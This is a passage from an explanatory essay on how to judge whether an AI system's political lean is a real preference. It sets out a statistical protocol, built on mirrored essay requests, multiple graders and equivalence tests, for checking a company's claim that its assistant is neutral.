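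Training on roughly 10,000 examples can change a model's political choices, including on questions outside the training set. This doesn't show where the original lean came from, just as curing a headache with aspirin doesn't show that a lack of aspirin caused it. The political change was measured with forced choices, so the model's essays might have changed less.

### Looking inside the model

If a lean is a preference, it should leave some trace in the model's internal activations, the numbers it calculates while processing text. Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes, which are weighted sums of these numbers, to predict the utility of each outcome. In larger models, the probes were nearly as accurate as the utilities fitted directly to the models' choices. The researchers take this as evidence that the models represent utility internally.

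A probe shows that a model contains information, but the model may not use that information to choose. Much of the ranking is also easy to guess from what the outcomes mean, since anything that can tell a nuclear war from a kayak could rank them. The probes covered outcomes in general, so they don't establish that a model represents left-wing policies as better than right-wing ones.

Tam's experiments with Llama were more directly about politics, because pushing the model along its partisan direction could reverse the stance of its answers. This shows that the direction affects what the model writes, but not that the model favours a side. To show a preference, researchers would have to find that the activations were already tilted towards one side during ordinary requests, and that removing this tilt also removed the lean from essays and advice. They would learn much more about the model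 from such a result than from another questionnaire.

### Which leans qualify?

The table applies the four criteria to four leans. Grok's conservative position on gender is relative to other companies' models.

| Lean | Coherence | Stability | Prediction | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left answers to forced political questions | strong overall, weaker between close options | survives rewording, but usually reverses for a conservative asker | mixed, with no clear link to Swiss votes | probably strengthened by later training |
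| GPT-4o's unequal valuation of lives | strong in forced choices | disappears when "no preference" is allowed | not shown for GPT-4o | unknown |
| Grok's No votes in Switzerland | similar for proposals from both sides | similar in four languages, weaker with the full text | unknown | unknown |
| Grok's conservative position on gender | not tested with a utility function | appears in English and Swedish | appears in short answers, writing tasks and role-play | suspected, but not shown |

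None of these leans clearly meets all four criteria. The left lean on questionnaires has the most evidence for coherence, but it varies with who is asking and its link to other tasks is uncertain, which counts against treating it as a general political preference. The evidence for prediction is stronger for Grok's position on gender, which three tests with different formats found, although they covered more than one version of Grok. That position matches Elon Musk's public views, which suggests a cause, but only xAI's training records or an experiment on its models could confirm one.

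Users can have a legitimate complaint about a lean whether or not it counts as a preference. If an assistant writes a weaker essay for school vouchers than against them, a student who supports vouchers gets worse help whether the cause is a preference, a quirk of the prompt or a pattern learned from newspapers. Conversely, a lean that meets all four criteria for a preference does users no harm if it appears only in forced choices that occur only in laboratory tests.

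Whether a lean is a preference of the model affects what a developer should do about it. If a single phrase in the system prompt causes the lean, deleting the phrase may be enough. If the lean belongs to the model, it is likely to appear in products with other prompts and on issues that no one has tested, and the developer may have to retrain the model. A critic who calls a lean a preference is predicting that it will appear in those places too, and should say where, such as in unprompted blog posts about rent control, so that others can check.

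## How should a test of neutrality be built?

A company that calls its assistant neutral is predicting how it will behave, but nobody can check that prediction until someone specifies what the assistant should do and how large a difference would count against the claim. The protocol below tests one narrow promise, that an assistant writes equally well for both sides. Most of the steps also work with a different score for other promises, such as not favouring a party when users ask for a verdict.

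### Stating the claim so that it could fail

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluating generative AI is a measurement problem familiar to social scientists. Their framework covers debates about both what a concept means and how to measure it. It helps to settle what neutrality means before testing for it, because someone who thinks a neutral assistant should match public opinion will reject even a well-run test of equal treatment.

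A testable version of the promise could read: "When users request persuasive essays on American policy issues, the average scores of essays for the left's position and essays for the right's position differ by less than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1." The behaviour is writing essays on request, and the baseline is equal treatment. The margin is 0.05, and any smaller difference counts as neutral. If graders pass or fail each essay, a difference of 0.05 means that 5 more essays in every 100 fail on one side than on the other.

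The tester has to set the margin before seeing any results. In *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) accept that researchers will choose different margins, but ask them to state and justify their choice. Some fields have a standard margin. For example, two versions of a drug count as equivalent if the 90 percent confidence interval for the ratio of their absorption in the body falls between 0.80 and 1.25. Political essays have no standard margin, but a tester could create one by showing readers pairs of essays with known differences in quality and finding the smallest difference that most of them notice.

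Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, suggests that psychologists who have no practical reason to prefer a particular margin use the smallest effect their study can reliably detect. This would be a poor rule for companies, because a company could get a wider margin by testing fewer topics.

The claim also needs a scope. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in a report for the American standards agency NIST, distinguish a model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark from its generalized accuracy on the wider range of questions the benchmark represents. A company could likewise claim to be neutral on 100 listed topics or on American policy issues in general, but the general claim needs much more evidence.

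### Topics and mirrored requests

A tester who picks topics by hand can influence the result without meaning to, so the choice should follow a published rule. For example, the tester could list every policy question that a named pollster asked in the past two years, keep those on which each side's position has at least 30 percent support among its own party's voters, and draw 100 at random. Publishing the rule and the analysis plan in advance also limits cheating. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites a re-analysis of studies that used language models to label text, which found that someone free to choose the model and prompt could have reversed the direction of 68 percent of the significant results.

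The topics also have to differ from one another. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) shows why using GSM-Symbolic, a maths test that generates many variants of a problem from one template. Scores on 100 problems varied from one draw to the next with a standard deviation of 2.65 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.24 points when they came from only ten. We would similarly learn much less from ten questions about gun control than from ten questions on separate issues.

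For each topic, the tester writes two requests that differ only in the side they take, such as an essay arguing that states should ban assault weapons and one arguing that they should not. This creates a trap. Most of the pairs that Amayuelas and colleagues graded were even-handed, but in the unequal ones the passage in favour was usually the better one. Suppose essays in favour score 0.1 higher whatever their politics, and the left is in favour on 80 of the 100 topics. The left's average advantage is then

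0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.06

The model would exceed the margin without having any political lean. To prevent this, the tester should choose topics so that the left is in favour on half of them and the right is in favour on the other half.

The two requests must also be equally strong. When Chalkidis had Claude write one-sided prompts, he instructed it to match the two sides in intensity and to convey a stance by more than loaded words. A prompt could take a contested claim for granted, start from one side's framing, emphasise one side's facts, or cite an authority that one side trusts. The same list can also be used to check a finished pair. If the request for a weapons ban cites a doctors' association, the request against it should cite something of similar standing. People from each side should also confirm that they could imagine making their side's request. Chalkidis criticises *IssueBench*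 for including "climate change is good", a position that hardly anyone holds.

Each request needs several wordings, because any single wording may have quirks. *Position* (2025), a different paper from Wallach's with the same main title, recommends at least three rephrasings of each question.

### Crossing the conditions

The tester then combines every request with every asker and language. Three askers are enough to start with: one progressive, one conservative and one whose politics the prompt doesn't mention. Each requests both essays, because if only progressives requested left-wing essays, the tester couldn't tell whether the asker's politics or the essay's side had affected the quality. The prompt can explain that the essay is for a debating class, where people often have to argue for views they don't share.

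With English and Spanish as the languages and five repeats of each prompt, the size of the test is

100 topics × 2 sides × 3 askers × 2 languages × 5 repeats = 6,000 responses

Adding a second format, such as a 30-word limit, doubles this to 12,000. Designs with many more factors quickly become too large to run in full. *Navigating the digital spectrum* had 134,400 possible combinations of language, wording and format for each political persona, and tested 300 of them. It chose them by Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads a sample so that each setting of each factor appears about equally often. This method works well for estimating the average effect of each factor but can't reveal every interaction between factors.

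The second language needs two independent translations, because one translator's choice of words could be mistaken for an effect of the language. Amayuelas and colleagues had a model check the 225 translated words that told the assistants to stay neutral or to take a side, such as "supporting" and "critical of". The model flagged 29 of them for a possible problem with the stance they conveyed.

### Scoring the answers

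Before anyone judges quality, the tester sorts the responses into the three categories that Kashif and colleagues recommend: full answers, answers that begin with a disclaimer, and refusals. The gap in refusal rates between the two sides is a separate outcome with its own margin. The tester should report it next to the quality scores, along with bounds on how much the missing essays could have changed the results.

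When a model refuses to write one essay in a pair, the other essay also has nothing to be compared with. Amayuelas and colleagues ran one analysis that left out the affected results only for the model that had refused, and another that left out that language and topic for all 11 models. The second approach compares models on the same topics, but one very cautious model could remove the most contested topics from every model's results. Their finding about language held in both analyses. There were 2.86 refusals to argue against a position for every refusal to argue for it, and three models accounted for most of the imbalance.

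The tester can't hide an essay's side from the graders, but can remove the model's name and the description of the asker, label the essays A and B, put them in random order, and avoid telling graders which side is expected to do worse. The graders should come from developers whose models are not under test. Chalkidis used three, from China, the European Union and the United States.

The choice of grader can determine whether a model is judged neutral. In the study by Amayuelas and colleagues, three graders from different developers judged the same pairs and called between 85.9 and 97.2 percent of them even-handed. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that if a grader tends to favour a particular model, only adding graders, not topics, reduces the error. A simple safeguard is to run the whole analysis separately for each grader and accept a claim of neutrality only if the model passes with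 all of them.

A test may also find no lean because it can't detect one. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, the smallest model was near the centre of the Political Compass, but its individual answers pointed left or right no more consistently than chance. To check for this, the tester can plant a lean by weakening some of the essays for the right before grading. If each weakened essay should lose 0.2 points and a quarter of the topics are affected, the measured lean should move by 0.05. A test that misses the planted lean can't support a claim of neutrality. Rozado's two deliberately partisan models served a similar purpose.

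### The signed and the absolute difference

Let Lₜ be the average score of the left's essays on topic t, and Rₜ the average score of the right's. The difference for that topic is

dₜ = Lₜ − Rₜ

With N topics, the signed mean is

D = (1/N) × Σ dₜ

and the mean absolute difference is

A = (1/N) × Σ |dₜ|

Suppose a libertarian-sounding model writes better for the left on 50 social topics and better for the right on 50 economic topics, by 0.3 points each. The average signed difference, D, is 0 because the opposite leans cancel, while the average absolute difference, A, is 0.3. The model favours neither side overall, but every user with a view on one of those topics gets either better or worse help than an opponent. A report should therefore give both numbers. The grading instructions in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) make this easy because the grader records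 the size of an asymmetry, from 0 to 2, separately from its direction.

Random errors cancel in D, but they push the absolute difference, A, upwards, because a difference of −0.1 counts as +0.1. If a model treats both sides exactly alike and each dₜ has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, A will still be about 0.08. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that many common measures of gaps between groups have this kind of statistical bias. When they corrected for it in one real dataset, gaps that had looked statistically significant no longer were.

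One remedy is to split each topic's repeats in half, calculate dₜ for each half, multiply the two values and average the products over all topics. If the differences are only noise, the two halves are unrelated and the average is close to zero. For the libertarian model, the average is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and its square root gives the true size of 0.3.

Leans can also cancel across askers. Suppose D is 0.02 when the prompt doesn't mention the asker's politics, 0.12 for the progressive and −0.08 for the conservative. The average is 0.02, comfortably within the margin, although the model writes better for whichever side the asker supports. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) deals with a similar problem by measuring how far each politically slanted version of a prompt moves the answer from a baseline. Here the two shifts are

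Progressive: 0.12 − 0.02 = +0.10

Conservative: −0.08 − 0.02 = −0.10

Equal and opposite shifts suggest that the model adapts to both askers to the same degree. If only one shift were large, the model would be adapting mainly to one asker. *Framing the Narrative* also counts how often changing a politically loaded term moves the answer across the neutral midpoint. This measure is stricter because it excludes small shifts that stay on one side of the midpoint.

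### Where the variation comes from

If the test includes several models, a variance decomposition shows which parts of the design matter most. In its simplest form, each measured difference is a sum:

difference = overall mean + model + topic + wording + asker + noise

If these parts are independent, their variances add up:

Var(d) = σ²(model) + σ²(topic) + σ²(wording) + σ²(asker) + σ²(noise)

Statistical software can estimate each term. If the topic term is large and the model term small, a ranking of companies would not be very informative. A large wording term means that a tester who used only one wording could easily have got a different result. A large asker term suggests that the models adapt their answers to the person asking.

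The simple sum leaves out combinations, which can matter more than the separate parts. Amayuelas and colleagues found that the effect of language depended almost entirely on the topic, so a fuller analysis would include a term for each combination of topic and language. Each prompt also needs to be run more than once. *Ask Which, Not How Good* uses three runs because, with only one response to each prompt, noise can't be separated from effects specific to that exact combination.

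The largest source of variance differs from one kind of test to another. In a safety test that Messing analysed, the choice of graders accounted for 43.8 percent of the variance and the prompt's wording for less than 0.5 percent. In a multiple-choice knowledge test, which needed no grader, about 80 percent came from differences between questions. Messing therefore recommends running a small pilot before spending the full budget. On the safety test, using three wordings and three graders instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49 percent, at nine times the cost. Five wordings, three graders and eight repeats would have cut it by only about 5 percent more, at 120 times the original cost.

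### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Suppose the 100 topics give a signed mean of 0.03 in favour of the left, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.4 across topics. The standard error is 0.4/√100 = 0.04, so the 95 percent interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.11, and the true lean could be twice the margin. But the mean is less than one standard error from zero, so the result is not statistically significant, and the company announces that its assistant has "no significant political bias".

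A non-significant result can mean that the lean is tiny or that the test is too small to find it. If such a result counted as a pass, almost any assistant would pass a test with only five topics. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), a study of whether shrunken models still perform like the originals, makes the same point: "Detection is not certification". Even trained researchers often treat a non-significant result as evidence of no effect. Lakens found 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", and almost all of them relied on a non-significant result. Very large tests have the opposite problem. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) notes that with more than 11,000 paired trials, an effect far too small to matter will still be statistically significant.

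An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. It starts from the assumption that the lean is at least as large as the margin, m, and asks whether the data rule this out in both directions. If s is the standard deviation across topics, the tester calculates

t₁ = (D + m) / (s/√N)

t₂ = (D − m) / (s/√N)

A t₁ above about 1.645 rules out a lean of m or more to the right, and a t₂ below about −1.645 rules out one of m or more to the left. The assistant passes only if both conditions hold. This is the same as requiring the whole 90 percent interval,

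D ± 1.645 × s/√N

to lie between −m and +m. The interval is 90 percent instead of the usual 95 because each of the two tests allows a 5 percent chance of error.

With a margin of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.4, 100 topics give an interval of ±0.066. This is wider than the margin, so the assistant would fail even if its mean difference were zero. The assistant can pass only if the test has at least about 175 topics. With 400 topics the interval is ±0.033, and the assistant passes if its mean difference is within about 0.017 of zero. The table shows four possible results with 400 topics, where positive numbers favour the left.

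| Mean difference | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.023 to 0.043 | neutral within the margin |
| 0.03 | −0.003 to 0.063 | undecided |
| 0.06 | 0.027 to 0.093 | leans left, but possibly by less than the margin |
| 0.10 | 0.067 to 0.133 | leans left by more than the margin |

Even a perfectly neutral assistant would pass the test with 400 topics only about six times in ten, so failing it does not prove a lean. By Lakens's formula, the test would need about 548 topics for a neutral assistant to pass four times in five.

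Readers who disagree with the chosen margin can apply their own if the tester also reports the smallest margin the assistant would have passed, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* does for its results. Here that margin is the size of D plus 1.645 standard errors, or 0.063 for the second row. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) takes the simpler approach of repeating its equivalence test with margins of 3 and 7 percentage points as well as the original 5.

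To support a claim of neutrality across all three askers and both languages, an assistant has to pass the test in each of the six combinations. Critics, in turn, can't treat a significant lean in any one of the six as sufficient evidence of bias, because a perfectly neutral assistant has about a 26 percent chance of showing at least one if the results are independent.

### Why more repeats can't replace more topics

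It is much easier to run the same prompts again than to write new ones, so a company might try to narrow the interval with more repeats. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, give the formula that shows why this fails. If σ²(b) is the variance between topics, σ²(w) the noise in a single run and R the number of repeats, then

Var(D) = (σ²(b) + σ²(w)/R) / N

Repeats reduce only the noise between runs, while the number of topics, N, divides both that noise and the variance between topics. Suppose that, after averaging over askers and languages, the variance between topics is 0.15 and the noise in a single run adds 0.05. With five repeats, the total variance is 0.15 + 0.05/5 = 0.16, which gives the standard deviation of 0.4 in the example.

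| Topics | Repeats | Responses | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 6,000 | ±0.066 |
| 100 | 50 | 60,000 | ±0.064 |
| 400 | 5 | 24,000 | ±0.033 |
| 500 | 1 | 6,000 | ±0.033 |

Ten times as many repeats barely narrow the interval, while spreading the original 6,000 responses over 500 topics halves it. Zhou and colleagues found the same limit on 99 programming problems, where even unlimited repeats would have narrowed the interval by only 14 percent for the median model and by at most 23 percent for any model. Two or three runs were enough to estimate the noise. Essays may be noisier than code, but the political evidence so far is similar. When Törnberg and Schimmel went from one run to four, their estimates of how unevenly each model adapted to the two parties changed by at most 0.023. It is therefore sensible to repeat a small share of the prompts and use the rest of the responses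 for new topics.

Finding 500 different topics could be difficult, since *IssueBench* found only 212 issues in 1.77 million messages. A tester could instead use fewer topics and score them more finely, which may reduce the standard deviation. When single essays are graded pass or fail, the standard deviation is 0.4 if the two sides get different grades on 16 percent of topics, with each side favored in half of those. If scoring on a scale with more steps and averaging over several wordings lowered it to 0.2, 100 topics would give a margin of error of ±0.033.

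The company could also claim neutrality on only the 100 listed topics, but it would then have to publish the list. Differences between topics would no longer add uncertainty, because the claim would cover no other topics. Repeats would help here, because only the noise would remain. In the example, the interval would shrink to about ±0.016.

### What different results imply

Whether a lean is an artefact depends partly on the claim being tested. A lean that appears only under a 30-word limit is an artefact in a test of ordinary essays, but a real problem for a product that limits answers to 30 words. Many results will be mixed. In the replication of the Post's audit, for example, the instructions explained much of GPT-5.5's lean but not all of it.

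A lean that holds in every combination of asker, language and format is the best candidate for a preference of the model. It could still come from something all the combinations share, such as the topic list, so the tester should also check whether it predicts the model's behavior on a different task.

| Result | Most likely explanation | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| The lean vanishes without the word limit | artefact of the format | test the lengths that users normally receive |
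| It appears with one set of wordings only | artefact of the wording | have people from both sides rewrite the requests |
| It appears with one grader only | artefact of the grading | add graders, including people |
| It appears in one language only | translation, or what the model learned in that language | use a second, independent translation |
| It is near zero with no stated politics but follows a declared partisan | adaptation to the asker | give less direct clues, such as an employer |
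| It is present with no stated politics and reverses for one partisan | a default lean combined with adaptation | describe several ordinary askers without stating their politics |
| The signed mean is near zero but the absolute difference is large, even after correcting for noise | opposite leans on different topics | publish the results by topic |
| Essays are equally good but refusals are uneven | unequal willingness to help | compare refusals on requests of equal risk |
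| The lean holds in every combination and predicts a new task | preference of the model | look for its origin in training |
| Every combination passes the equivalence test and the graders detect a planted lean | neutrality, for this behaviour and this margin | repeat after each update to the model |
| The interval crosses the edge of the margin | undecided | add topics |
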